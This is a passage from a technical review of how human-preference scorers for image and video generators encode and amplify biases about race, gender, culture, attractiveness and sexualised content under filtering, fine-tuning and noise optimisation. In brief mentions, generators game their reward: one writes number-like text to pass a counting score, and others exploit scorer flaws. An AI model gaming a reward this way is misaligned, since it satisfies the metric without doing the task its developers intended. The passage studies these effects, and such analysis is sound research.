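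BLIP's success doesn't show what HPSv3 can do, since they are different models. The leaderboard comparison is also weak, because the paintings and the generated images had different prompts. LAPIS would allow a better test, because art historians have grouped its 27 styles by how abstract they are. A researcher could check whether HPSv3 scores fall as paintings become more abstract, and whether they fall further than human viewers' ratings of the same works.

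### Cultural details in generated scenes

These experiments mostly use Western images and ideas of style. For ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series, there seems to be no published audit of non-Western art like the one at the Metropolitan Museum. Such work is recent even for general vision-language models. *HanMoVLM* (2026) claims to be the first study of expert-level evaluation of Chinese painting. The closest evidence on preference models comes from generated scenes of family life, festivals and religious ceremonies.

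For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected 3,637 such images for ten countries, including India, Iran, Brazil and Poland. Three people from the relevant country rated each image, checking both what the prompt stated and unstated details, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. HPSv2's scores matched their overall ratings relatively poorly. The best automatic method reached a correlation of only 0.31, but the raters' correlation with one another was just 0.42, so no scorer could have done very well.

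A weak correlation shows that HPSv2 misses much of what these raters noticed, but not that it favours Western scenes. Nayak and colleagues suggest that HPSv2's raters and prompts were not diverse enough, though their results include evidence that preference training can help. UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained on human preferences with no special focus on culture, reached a correlation of 0.28 with the overall rating, twice that of the model it started from.

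PickScore also does better than CLIP on cultural images. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, turned the CulturalFrames ratings into 3,323 pairs of images made from the same prompt. PickScore gave the higher score to the image local raters preferred in 68.0% of pairs, and CLIP did so in 52.6%. CLIP did better than PickScore on the deliberately unconventional pictures tested by Guo and colleagues. This is probably because the better-made picture of a cultural scene is often also the more accurate one, so favouring quality helps, whereas in Guo and colleagues' test quality conflicted with following the prompt.

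PickScore's 68.0% is also close to the 70.5% it reached on its own test set, so there is little sign that it is especially weak on cultural prompts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Chang and Chen removed the pairs with the closest ratings, which probably made their test easier. An average over ten countries could also hide a lower accuracy for Iran or India than for Canada or Germany. The scorer that Chang and Chen trained on pairs from the same collection reached 83.5%, so the images contain information about local preferences that PickScore doesn't use.

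Aesthetic scores can miss cultural errors. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), image-editing models repeatedly changed pictures to represent one of six countries, including Kenya, Korea and the United States. People from those countries rated the results on image quality and cultural representation, and over five rounds of editing their ratings fell sharply for most combinations of model and country. The automatic aesthetic score changed much less and did not reflect the loss of cultural detail. A developer who kept the highest-scoring edit could easily keep one that local viewers would reject.

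Raters from the same country don't always agree about what is accurate. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), two French-speaking Swiss raters gave a generated picture of a person in Switzerland 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while a German-speaking Swiss rater gave it 1. Swiss and Irish participants, like Mexican ones, complained that generators "Americanised" their countries. A test that put all European and North American images into one Western group would miss this bias.

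## Why a small score gap can produce a large shift in images

Suppose 20% of the doctors a generator draws are women, and a scorer scores their pictures an average of 0.5 standard deviations lower than pictures of men. The scores for each gender follow a bell curve of the same width. This gap is slightly smaller than the 0.60 that Cai and colleagues measured between men and women with HPSv2.0. A random picture of a woman would still score higher than a random picture of a man 36% of the time.

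But developers mostly use scorers to find or create pictures with unusually high scores, and women are much rarer among those pictures.

### Filtering and best-of-n selection

In this example, pictures of women have an average score of 0, pictures of men have an average score of 0.5, and the standard deviation is 1. The table shows what happens when a developer keeps only the pictures that score above a cut-off.

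| Cut-off | Pictures kept | Women's share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 91% | 18.4% |
| 0 | 65% | 15.3% |
| 1 | 28% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5.2% |

A lenient filter barely changes the mix of men and women, but a strict one removes most of the pictures of women. A bell curve falls away faster the further it gets from its centre, and the women's curve is centred half a standard deviation lower than the men's. A picture of a man is therefore 2.4 times as likely as a picture of a woman to score about 2, and 4 times as likely to score about 3.

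Real filters can be stricter than any in the table. LAION's cut-off of 6.5 kept about one in 3,800 of its images with English captions. A filter that strict would leave women in about 3% of the pictures in this example. But the LAION predictor probably favours women, so its filter would shift the mix towards them.

These results assume that scores vary equally within the two groups. If the women's scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, a cut-off of 3 would leave their share at exactly 20%, and a stricter cut-off would raise it. Predicting the effect of a strict filter therefore requires knowing the spread of each group's scores as well as the gap between their averages.

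Best-of-n selection becomes stricter as n grows. With two images to choose from, 15.6% of the selected doctors are women. The share falls to 12.6% with four images, 8.9% with 16 and 6.7% with 64. Each further reduction requires many more images, so the cost of generating them limits the shift.

### Fine-tuning with a penalty

Fine-tuning can go further because it changes how often the generator produces each image. To stop the model from changing too much, developers can subtract a penalty for leaving the base model. Let p₀(x) be the base model's probability of producing image x for a given prompt, p(x) the tuned model's probability and r(x) the score. Training then tries to maximise

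average of r(x) − β × KL(p, p₀)

Both terms are averages over images from the tuned model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)). It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best possible result has a simple form:

p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can show that p* is the best result by rearranging the formula to give r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z and substituting this into the objective. The terms with p₀ cancel, leaving β log Z − β × KL(p, p*). The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model, so the objective is highest when KL(p, p*) is zero, which happens only when p equals p*.

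The base model's probability for each image is therefore multiplied by exp(r/β), up to the constant Z. If the men's scores have the same distribution as the women's but sit higher by a fixed gap, the average multiplier for men is exp(gap/β) times the one for women. The odds of a man change by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × exp(gap/β)

The old odds in the example are 4 to 1. The table gives β in standard deviations of the score.

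| β | Women's share after tuning | Rise in average score within each gender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2% | 1 standard deviation |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 4 standard deviations |
| 0.1 | 0.17% | 10 standard deviations |

The last row is unrealistic, because a generator is unlikely to produce pictures that score ten standard deviations above its usual output. A rise of three standard deviations is plausible. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) raised the average LAION aesthetic score for the prompt "wolf" from 5.95 to 6.63. The standard error of 0.03 over 50 images implies a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the average rose by roughly three standard deviations. In the example, the same rise would leave women at about 5%.

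The formula assumes that the generator can represent any mix of images and that training reaches the optimum. Unequal spreads affect the result here too. If the standard deviation of scores for images of women were 1.2, tuning with β at 0.25 would raise their share to about 53%, despite their lower average score.

If the gap is zero and the distributions match, the multiplier is the same for both groups and women stay at 20%. A neutral scorer therefore preserves the base model's skew. With β at 0.25, the scorer would have to favour women by about 0.35 standard deviations to produce an even split.

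The penalty also does little to protect a small group. When β is 0.25, the total divergence in the example is about 8.1. Only 0.12 of this comes from the change in the gender mix, and the rest comes from changes within each gender. Even removing women entirely would contribute only 0.22. A developer who monitors the total divergence could easily miss that most of the women have disappeared.

The same formula can make a rare kind of image more common if the scorer favours it. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "Four roses", which is also the name of a whiskey brand, and the model tended to draw whiskey. After they fine-tuned it with ImageReward, it drew flowers, and the average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

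### Without a penalty

As β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring image. The ideal model would then produce the same image of a doctor every time, with no variety in pose, lighting, background or gender. This would happen even if the average scores for women and men were identical, because the single highest-scoring image would still determine the doctor's gender.

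In practice, training stops before it reaches this point, but researchers have come close. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports that one version of its method produced the same image for every prompt within two training epochs. High scores can also come from flaws in the scorer. When Black and colleagues rewarded a model for drawing the requested number of animals, it learned to write text resembling the number, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

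### How the fine-tuning methods work

Methods for fine-tuning differ in how they use the score and in what keeps the model close to its starting point.

Black and colleagues introduced DDPO, a reinforcement learning method that treats each denoising step as a decision. The program generates 256 images, scores the finished pictures and compares each score with the average for the same prompt. It then makes the steps that led to above-average pictures more likely and the others less likely. In the example, the average score for pictures of women starts about 0.4 standard deviations below the prompt's average, while the average for pictures of men starts 0.1 above it. Each update therefore tends to make women less likely, even though many pictures of women score well.

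DDPO limits how far each update can move the model from its previous version, but many small updates can still take it far from the base model. Black and colleagues did not penalize distance from the base model, and for their example images they chose by hand the last version before quality began to deteriorate.

DPOK is similar but adds the KL penalty. Calculating the divergence between finished images is impractical, so Fan and colleagues add up the divergences at each denoising step, which gives an upper bound on that divergence. When they tested the prompt "A green colored rabbit", the model could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes without the penalty, but had high ImageReward and aesthetic scores with it. This is evidence that the penalty preserves image quality, but a prompt about a rabbit can't show whether it preserves the mix of people.

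Black and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a penalty may do no more than stopping early. If so, the shift in images depends mostly on how far the scores rise, whichever method a developer uses. The worked example is consistent with this. A penalty with β at 0.43 raises the average score by about 2.3 standard deviations, roughly as much as selecting the best of 64 images, and both leave women at about 7%.

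Reinforcement learning needs only the score. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes DRaFT, a method that also uses the scorer's gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would change the score. DRaFT traces this gradient back through the denoising steps and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. With the LAION predictor as the scorer, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a reinforcement learning method.

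DRaFT has no penalty, and Clark and colleagues found that its images improved at first but eventually became very similar to one another. Because the training changes only a small set of added weights, a developer can scale those weights down afterwards to get a model between the base and the tuned version. This should restore some of the base model's variety but lower the score.

AlignProp, a method from Prabhudesai and colleagues, also uses the scorer's gradient, but traces it back through a random number of denoising steps to stop the model from collapsing to a single image. Randomizing the steps doesn't require the model to keep the base model's mix of people, so a consistent score gap can still shift that mix.

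They also switched off the added weights during different parts of denoising. The early steps mostly determined what was in the picture, while the later ones determined fine detail. One version of DRaFT traces the gradient only through the last step, but this can still change who appears in the image, because the generator uses the same added weights at every step, including the early ones.

Diffusion-DPO doesn't need a separate scorer. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as following direct preference optimisation, which rearranges the formula for p* so that the tuned and base models' probabilities for an image define its score. Diffusion-DPO then trains the generator on pairs of images so that this implied score predicts which image people chose. The comparison with the base model acts as a penalty.

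The preference remains even without a scorer, because it is still in the raters' recorded choices. Suppose raters choose a male doctor over an otherwise equal female doctor 55% of the time, and the base model draws equal numbers of each. Ideal training would multiply the odds of a man by (0.55/0.45) to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1 on the implied score's own scale, the share of doctors who are men would rise from half to 88%.

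Many newer methods use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) covers alongside DDPO. GRPO generates a group of images for one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each image's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The rest of the update resembles DDPO's. The standard objective includes a KL penalty, but developers can set its weight to zero, so knowing that a method uses GRPO isn't enough to tell whether anything restrains the model.

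Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small gap more important over time. Suppose training makes all the doctors equally sharp and well lit, which halves the spread of scores within each gender. If the raw gap between men and women stays the same, the gap measured in standard deviations grows from 0.5 to 1, and gender becomes a larger part of what the model learns from. DDPO also standardises scores for each prompt, so it has the same weakness.

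### Noise optimisation

Abdel Magid and colleagues used a noise-optimisation method called ReNO for their experiments. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, built it for generators that turn noise into a picture in a single step, because tracing a gradient through dozens of steps is slow and unstable. The program generates a picture, scores it, calculates how each number in the noise affects the score and moves the noise slightly in the direction that raises it. It repeats this 50 times and keeps the highest-scoring picture. The update rule is:

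ε_new = ε + η × gradient of [K(ε) + λ × R(G(ε, prompt), prompt)]

Here ε is the noise, G the generator and R the scorer. The step size is η, and λ sets the weight of the score. K keeps the noise close to what the generator expects:

K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

The noise consists of d numbers, and ‖ε‖ is its length as a vector. K is highest when the length is the square root of d − 1, which is about 128 for a typical noise array of 16,384 numbers. K therefore discourages noise that is too strong or too weak, but it depends only on the length. Two noise vectors of the same length can produce a female doctor and a male doctor, so K does not keep the program from moving between them.

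The formula for p* doesn't describe ReNO, which follows a gradient from one starting point instead of changing the probabilities of all images. But an average score gap still makes ReNO more likely to move in some directions than others.

Eyring and colleagues limit the number of optimisation steps partly to avoid images that exploit a scorer's flaws. For the same reason, they combine four scorers, HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP, each weighted separately. The gap in the combined score is the weighted sum of the separate gaps, so opposite preferences can partly cancel and shared ones add up. In their tests, images from different starting noises became more varied, but the measures compared whole images, not the groups depicted. Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised for one scorer at a time and ran 100 steps, so their results don't show how combining four scorers affects the people pictured.

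### Repeated rounds

So far each calculation has used a scorer once. Black and colleagues also tested a simpler method with several rounds. In each round, the model generates images, the program discards the lowest-scoring 90%, and the model trains on the rest. In the example, the first round would reduce the share of women among the doctors from 20% to 8.8%. If each new model reproduces the share in the images it trained on, and its scores have the same gap and spread, the share would fall to 3.5% after the second round and 1.4% after the third. Each round cuts the odds that a doctor is a woman by about three-fifths.

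When training with a KL penalty is repeated, the size of the shift depends on which model the penalty is measured against. If each round uses the latest model as the new base, the multipliers compound, and four rounds with β at 1 have the same effect as one round with β at 0.25. If every round uses the original base model, the optimum stays the same, so extra rounds don't compound the shift.

The effect can also compound across the stages of production. Suppose a developer filters training images at a cut-off of 1, trains a generator on them, fine-tunes it with β at 1 and then selects the best of four outputs. Filtering, fine-tuning or selection alone would leave women in at least 11% of the pictures, but all three together would leave them in about 4%. This assumes that each stage has the same gap and that the generator produces a fresh range of scores each time. Scorers with opposite preferences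 would partly cancel each other's effects.

Abdel Magid and colleagues warn that biases could compound exponentially as developers use more synthetic images, but they don't measure this. Black and colleagues measured the effect of using more rounds, but their prompts were about animals and they tracked only the scores. More frequent rounds raised the scores up to a point and then lowered them, so bias may not compound as steadily in real training as it does in the arithmetic. A direct measurement would require repeating the rounds with prompts about people and recording the mix of people in the images after each one. It would also require a second run that trains on randomly chosen outputs, to separate the scorer's effect from the variety a model may lose just by repeatedly training on its own images.

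## What happens when single images are optimised for a score

Two teams have measured how optimising a single image changes the people in it. Both used ReNO, which leaves the generator fixed and adjusts only its starting noise. Abdel Magid and colleagues tracked perceived race, perceived gender and sexualised content, while Mannering and colleagues tracked attractiveness, gender and age.

The teams used one-step versions of three generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α. Developers make such models by distillation, which trains them to imitate a slower generator in a single step. Abdel Magid and colleagues point out that distilled models have their own biases, so the effects may differ in size in generators that take dozens of steps.

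### Preparing pictures of varied people

To test whether a scorer changes who appears in a picture, researchers need to start with pictures of varied people, made from a prompt that doesn't specify what kind of person to show. Sampling random noise is an inefficient way to get this variety, because a generator often draws the same kind of person for a prompt such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore searched for noise that would produce a chosen kind of person from a neutral prompt.

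They covered 15 occupations, two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White). For each combination, FLUX made three reference pictures from a prompt that named the race and gender. A program then adjusted random noise to make the one-step generator's picture resemble the references, as measured by CLIP. It took 200 steps with a prompt that still named the gender, then 200 more with the neutral prompt. They had first tried using the neutral prompt alone, but the search often failed to produce a picture of someone from the chosen group.

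The longer search often failed too. The 1,800 starting pictures showed 1,114 people labelled White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino. If the team ran the same number of searches for each group, at least three-quarters of the searches for Asian and Latino people combined produced someone labelled as another group. The team labelled every picture before and after optimisation, so these failures don't count as changes caused by a scorer.

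The labels come from the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits of people who reported their own race and gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues averaged the CLIP vectors of the portraits in each of eight groups, such as Black women, and assigned each generated picture to the group with the nearest average. This method has no "unclear" category, so even an ambiguous face gets one of four racial labels.

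ReNO then ran for 100 steps on each picture, using one scorer at a time. In a second set of runs, the team had it lower the score instead. They also tried both raising and lowering the score from their untrained control, a formula for visual detail called Incompression.

### Changes in perceived race

The first two columns of figures in the table show how often non-White people became White, averaged over the Asian, Black and Latino groups. The last two show the White share of all 1,800 pictures, which was 62% before optimisation. Most of these figures follow from the transition rates that Abdel Magid and colleagues report for each group.

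| Scorer | Non-White to White, score raised | Non-White to White, score lowered | White share, score raised | White share, score lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 25.4% | 95% | 52% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 30.4% | 90% | 63% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 13.9% | 67% | 60% |
| PickScore | 21.0% | 23.6% | 54% | 63% |
| LAION predictor | 19.9% | 27.4% | 44% | 66% |
| Incompression | 19.6% | 10.5% | 61% | 62% |

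Optimising images for HPS or ImageReward strongly shifted people from varied demographic groups towards one group. When the HPS score was raised, 93% of the Asian people, 86% of the Black people and 89% of the Latino people became White, while 99% of the White people stayed White. This agrees with the scores on matched images, where both models ranked White subjects highest.

PickScore and the LAION predictor instead shifted the racial mix away from White people. With PickScore, 16% of the White people became Black and only 8% of the Black people became White, which raised the Black share of all pictures from 26% to 35%. With the LAION predictor, 18% of the White people became Asian and 14% became Black. Whether optimisation converges on White people therefore depends on the scorer.

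Some of the changes may be errors in the labels. HPS is a version of CLIP, and the classifier also uses CLIP, so optimisation could move a picture's CLIP vector towards the White average without visibly changing the person much. ImageReward is built on BLIP, and its large shift suggests that the shared use of CLIP isn't the main cause. The Latino label looks the least reliable, since a third of the people labelled Latino were relabelled White even with Incompression. Asking people to label a sample of the pictures before and after optimisation would show how many of the changes are visible.

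### Do the pictures just return to the default?

The HPS and ImageReward results could also arise without any racial preference in the scorers. The prepared noise took 400 steps of searching to find, so it may be fragile. Any disturbance might undo the search and return the picture to what the generator usually draws for that prompt, which is often a White person. The many failed searches make this explanation more plausible, because they suggest that it is hard to get the generators to draw some groups from a neutral prompt.

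Incompression tests the simplest version of this idea. It splits a greyscale picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the same transform as JPEG compression to express each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns. It then estimates the share of fine patterns that are strong enough to matter. Abdel Magid and colleagues say in the main paper that this control maximises fine detail, but their supplement defines the reward as one minus the measure of detail, which favours smoother pictures.

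The discrepancy matters little here because the team ran the control in both directions for race, so one run must have added detail and the other removed it. Neither run turned more than about 20% of the non-White people White, and the overall White share barely changed. Running the optimiser for 100 steps is therefore not enough by itself to cause the convergence.

However, Incompression may disturb the noise less than HPS does, since a picture can become smoother or sharper without much change to its content. PickScore and the LAION predictor are better comparisons because they clearly changed the people pictured. Nearly half of the Asian people changed label with PickScore, and 36% of the White people did with the LAION predictor. If every large disturbance made the model default to White people, these runs would have raised the White share, but they lowered it.

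The reversed runs give the closest comparison for HPS because they start from the same prepared noise and change only the sign of the score's weight. After optimisation, 95% of the people were White when the score was raised and 52% when it was lowered. The fragility of the noise alone would not explain this difference.

ImageReward's reversed run is less clear, because the White share ended about where it started. Lowering a score can also spoil a picture, making the face harder to classify. Still, 76% of non-White people became White when the score went up, compared with 30% when it went down, so the direction matters for ImageReward too.

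These tests don't rule out a subtler version of the objection. Suppose a generator draws White doctors with fewer flaws than other doctors, perhaps because its training data contained more of them, and the prepared noise adds flaws to the other pictures. Raising the score would then move images towards White doctors, and lowering it would move them away, even if the scorer measured only image quality. Any convergence would be due to differences in how well the generator draws each group.

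The matched images are evidence against this, because HPS and ImageReward also ranked White subjects first in collections made in other ways. Researchers could test this more directly, without prepared noise, by generating thousands of ordinary pictures from a neutral prompt and optimising those that happen to show non-White people. This would take more computing time, but any changes would be much less likely to result from a return to the default.

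### Why the scorers' results are hard to compare

In ReNO, Abdel Magid and colleagues gave HPS a weight of 5, ImageReward and Incompression 1 each, the LAION predictor 0.1, PickScore 0.05 and CLIP 0.01.

The weights partly compensate for the scorers' different scales. For example, a portrait with scores of 0.30 from HPSv2.1, 0.79 from ImageReward and 20.52 from PickScore would have weighted scores of 1.50, 0.79 and 1.03. How far the noise moves depends on how steeply the weighted score rises as the noise changes, not on the score's level, and this steepness can vary widely between scorers with similar levels.

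The program also limits the size of each gradient, so the scorers' steps would be more equal if they all reached the limit. If CLIP's gradients usually stayed below it, a larger weight might have turned more than 36% of the non-White people White. How the scorers rank by size of effect is therefore less certain than the contrast between raising and lowering a single score. Measuring how far the noise moved in each run would make the scorers easier to compare.

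The settings, 100 steps with a single scorer, were also stronger than those Eyring and colleagues recommend for ReNO. Fewer steps with several scorers might produce a smaller shift.

### Changes in perceived gender

The same 1,800 pictures included 873 people labelled female and 927 labelled male. The table gives the share in each group whose label changed.

| Scorer | Female to male, score raised | Male to female, score raised | Female to male, score lowered | Male to female, score lowered |
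|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 38.6% | 9.6% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| CLIP | 25.8% | 13.4% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| HPS | 16.2% | 12.6% | 24.1% | 5.8% |
| PickScore | 11.1% | 11.9% | 14.0% | 2.7% |
| LAION predictor | 8.3% | 6.4% | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| Incompression | 8.8% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

Raising the ImageReward score reduced the female share of the pictures from 48.5% to about 35%. The effect mostly disappeared when the program lowered the score, so ImageReward seems to give higher scores to pictures of men for these prompts. CLIP has a similar but weaker pattern.

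The gender results for HPS are harder to interpret. Women became men more often when the program lowered the score than when it raised it. This is the opposite of what we would expect, because HPS ranked White men above White women in the matched images. HPS clearly affects perceived race in these runs, but the evidence that it pushes people towards one gender is weak.

One possible reason is that the prompts were not always gender-neutral. Each occupation came with a phrase describing what the person was doing, and in the supplement eight of the 15 phrases have a slot for "her" or "his", as in "chef cooking in her kitchen". If these words stayed in the prompts during optimisation, both the generator and the scorer had information about gender, and the changes would probably have been larger without it.

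Averaging over occupations may also hide opposite shifts, because the list includes nurses and secretaries as well as pilots and firefighters. CLIP changed more men into women than any other scorer did, but it also changed many women into men. This could mean that it moves people towards the gender it associates with each job. Separate results for each occupation would show whether male nurses became women while female pilots became men.

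### Sexualised images

For the experiment on sexualised content, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named the person's gender and often their race, so they didn't need prepared noise. All the prompts began with "full body photo", and many added an ordinary situation, such as riding a bike, eating a pizza or sitting on a bed. Two genders, six racial groups and 35 situations give 504 possible combinations, counting prompts that left out race, situation or both. None of the prompts asked for nudity or sexual content.

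The first of the team's two measures was a classifier from Freepik, an image company, that sorts pictures into four levels of NSFW ("not safe for work") content: neutral, low, medium and high. They counted a picture as NSFW if its most likely level was anything other than neutral, so the count includes mild cases.

The second measure was the share of the visible person that consists of bare skin below the face:

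skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothing + hair)

Each term is an area in pixels. Face skin appears only in the denominator because a close-up portrait would otherwise count as highly exposed. For both measures, the team subtracted the value before optimisation from the value afterwards.

Optimising for PickScore produced the largest overall increase in both the NSFW rate and skin exposure. It raised the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The largest increase in the NSFW rate for any scorer and generator together was 25 points, with PickScore and PixArt-α. ImageReward and the LAION predictor also raised the NSFW rate more for women than for men, at least with SD-Turbo.

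The examples include people losing their clothes and moving into sexualised poses. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that this contradicts a common assumption that noise optimisation makes large changes only when a picture fits the prompt poorly. A picture of a clothed woman eating a pizza, for example, already fits a request for a woman eating a pizza, so under that assumption it should change little.

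An NSFW classifier can have its own gender bias. If it flags a woman in a swimsuit more readily than a shirtless man, an equal loss of clothing would look like a larger increase for women. The skin measure doesn't depend on that judgement, and it gives a similar ratio between women and men, but it can't distinguish a sexual picture from an innocent beach photo. The researchers are concerned that optimisation exposes women more than men when the prompts differ only in gender, and they stress that bare skin isn't a problem in itself.

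PickScore's training data may be the cause. An earlier study cited by Abdel Magid and colleagues found child sexual abuse material in that data, the Pick-a-Pic dataset. If many of Pick-a-Pic's users wanted sexual pictures of women and chose the most explicit ones, PickScore could have learned to reward exposed skin even when the prompt is about pizza. To test this, researchers could remove the sexual prompts, retrain PickScore and repeat the experiment.

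ImageReward's annotators were told to consider harmlessness, but the model's results with SD-Turbo suggest that such an instruction doesn't fully remove this problem.

### Requests for an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues tested whether optimisation can override an explicit request. They gave each of the three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to raise the HPSv2.1 score of 5,000 images per generator. They ran only 20 optimisation steps, well within the range that ReNO's creators recommend.

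The result was measured with a version of the image model DINOv3 trained to predict how attractive people would find a face, from 0 to 1. Optimisation raised the average predicted attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 with PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo. SD-Turbo's faces were also suitably unattractive at first, and optimisation made them more attractive too.

SDXL-Turbo's smaller change probably reflects a smaller rise in score. Its average HPSv2.1 score rose by about two standard deviations of its original outputs' scores, compared with about seven for PixArt-α. Choosing the best of 64 images typically raises the score by only 2.3 standard deviations, so with a rise as large as PixArt-α's, even a modest bias in the score towards attractive faces could have a large effect.

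The objection that optimisation only returns the model to its default output is weak here, because these runs started from ordinary random noise. If optimisation only disturbed the noise, PixArt-α should have produced another typical image for the same prompt, with a predicted attractiveness near 0.15. A scorer that gave enough weight to the prompt should also have worked against the change.

The attractiveness predictor was trained on two collections of labelled photographs and matched only 81% of the yes-or-no labels in one of them. Averaging over thousands of images removes random errors, but not consistent ones. For example, optimisation may smooth the skin or improve the lighting, and the predictor may count either as facial attractiveness. The rise from 0.15 to 0.87 is probably too large to come entirely from such errors, but ratings from people would give a better estimate of its size.

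In a smaller experiment with PixArt-α, Mannering and colleagues used three prompts, which asked for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face. They optimised 100 images per prompt, each for 50 steps. Predicted attractiveness rose for all three prompts, and almost all the faces ended up looking very attractive, even when the prompt had asked for an unattractive one.

The team also used a separate classifier to label the gender, age and race of these 300 faces before and after optimisation. Most kept the same gender, but 61 changed from male to female and only 3 changed from female to male. This imbalance depends partly on how many men and women the generator drew at the start, because if it drew mostly men, few women could change. Most faces also stayed in the same age group, but nearly all those that changed became younger, often moving into the 16 to 24 group.

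The classifier labelled every face White both before and after optimisation, so this run can't show whether HPSv2.1 changes non-White people into White people. The results also reflect how strongly PixArt-α defaults to White faces when the prompt doesn't mention race. That default is why Abdel Magid and colleagues had to prepare their noise.

The gender results differ from the HPS runs on occupations, where 16% of women became men and 13% of men became women. The two teams may have used different releases. On Cai and colleagues' generated scenes, HPSv2.0 strongly favoured men, while HPSv2.1 slightly favoured women. That slight preference seems too small to explain a split of 61 to 3 by itself, so HPSv2.1 may favour women more strongly in close-up portraits than in everyday scenes. Its preference for attractive faces could also contribute, if the generator tends to make faces more feminine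 as it makes them more attractive.

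## What fine-tuning does to who is depicted and how varied the images are

Fine-tuning, unlike noise optimisation, affects every picture a generator makes afterwards. Mannering and colleagues found that ten of the 18 open-weight models on LMArena's image leaderboard in August 2026 had gone through some training towards human preferences. Three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear on this point.

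The most detailed counts of who is depicted before and after such training come from video generators. Developers often tune these generators by scoring individual frames with scorers built for still images.

### Two tuned video models

Cai and colleagues compared two base models with tuned versions that other teams had released. InstructVideo is ModelScope fine-tuned with HPSv2.0, and T2V-Turbo is VideoCrafter-2 tuned with HPSv2.1 and two models that link video and text.

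The prompts described the same 42 activities as the tests on still images. One set of 42 prompts mentioned only "a person", and another set of 294 also named one of seven ethnic groups. Each model made ten videos per prompt. Three vision-language models labelled the main person's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video, and majority votes combined these into one label per video. In a check on 400 videos, the final labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators 99% of the time for gender but only 83% for ethnicity.

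The researchers measured gender skew using the prompts that named an ethnic group. They subtracted the number of women from the number of men and divided by the total, so 0 means equal numbers and 1 means only men. The average skew rose from 0.48 (74% men) with ModelScope to 0.53 (76% men) with InstructVideo, and from 0.76 (88% men) with VideoCrafter-2 to 0.83 (92% men) with T2V-Turbo.

The first of these increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11), although the increase among Black people, from 70% to 76% men, is statistically significant. The second increase is statistically significant (p = 0.009). Among Black people, the share of men rose from 81% with VideoCrafter-2 to 90% with T2V-Turbo.

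Most of the skew was there before tuning, and its source is uncertain. In WebVid-10M, a collection of captioned videos used to train the base models, women slightly outnumber men in these activities, with an average skew of −0.11. Cai and colleagues suggest that the base models' skew toward men comes from the image generators they were built on.

### Correcting the figures for ethnicity

The researchers measured ethnicity using the 42 prompts that mentioned only "a person". They report each group's share minus the share it would have if all groups appeared equally often. With seven groups, that equal share is 1/7, or 14.3%, so no result should be lower than −0.143. But the table gives −0.195 for Black people with ModelScope, which would mean a negative share.

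The figures make sense if the equal share is one divided by the number of groups that appeared in a model's videos. That share is 20% for ModelScope, whose videos showed five groups, and 25% for T2V-Turbo, whose videos showed four. With these baselines, each model's shares add up to 100%, and nearly every entry corresponds to a whole number of videos out of 420. The table below gives the corrected counts.

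| People pictured | ModelScope | InstructVideo | VideoCrafter-2 | T2V-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 407 (96.9%) | 413 (98.3%) | 374 (89.0%) | 373 (88.8%) |
| East Asian | 8 | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| Middle Eastern | 1 | 2 | 19 | 43 |
| Black | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Latino | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Indian or Southeast Asian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 91% White figure quoted earlier for ModelScope comes from the paper's text, which adds 1/7 to the reported deviation. The corrected share is about 97%.

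The correction matters most for T2V-Turbo. Cai and colleagues report that tuning reduced the dominance of White people, but their figures imply a White share of about 89% both before and after tuning. The White deviation from the baseline fell mainly because one group disappeared, which raised the baseline from 20% to 25%. The paper reports this fall as highly significant (p = 0.0001), but the significance test has the same problem.

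The larger changes were among the other groups. The number of videos showing East Asian people fell from 21 to three, while the number showing Middle Eastern people rose from 19 to 43. Four videos showed Black people before tuning and none did after, but if tuning had no effect, there would still be about a one in 16 chance that all four came from the base model. The drop for East Asian people is much stronger evidence of a change, although errors in the ethnicity labels could account for some of it.

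### One model tuned with three scorers

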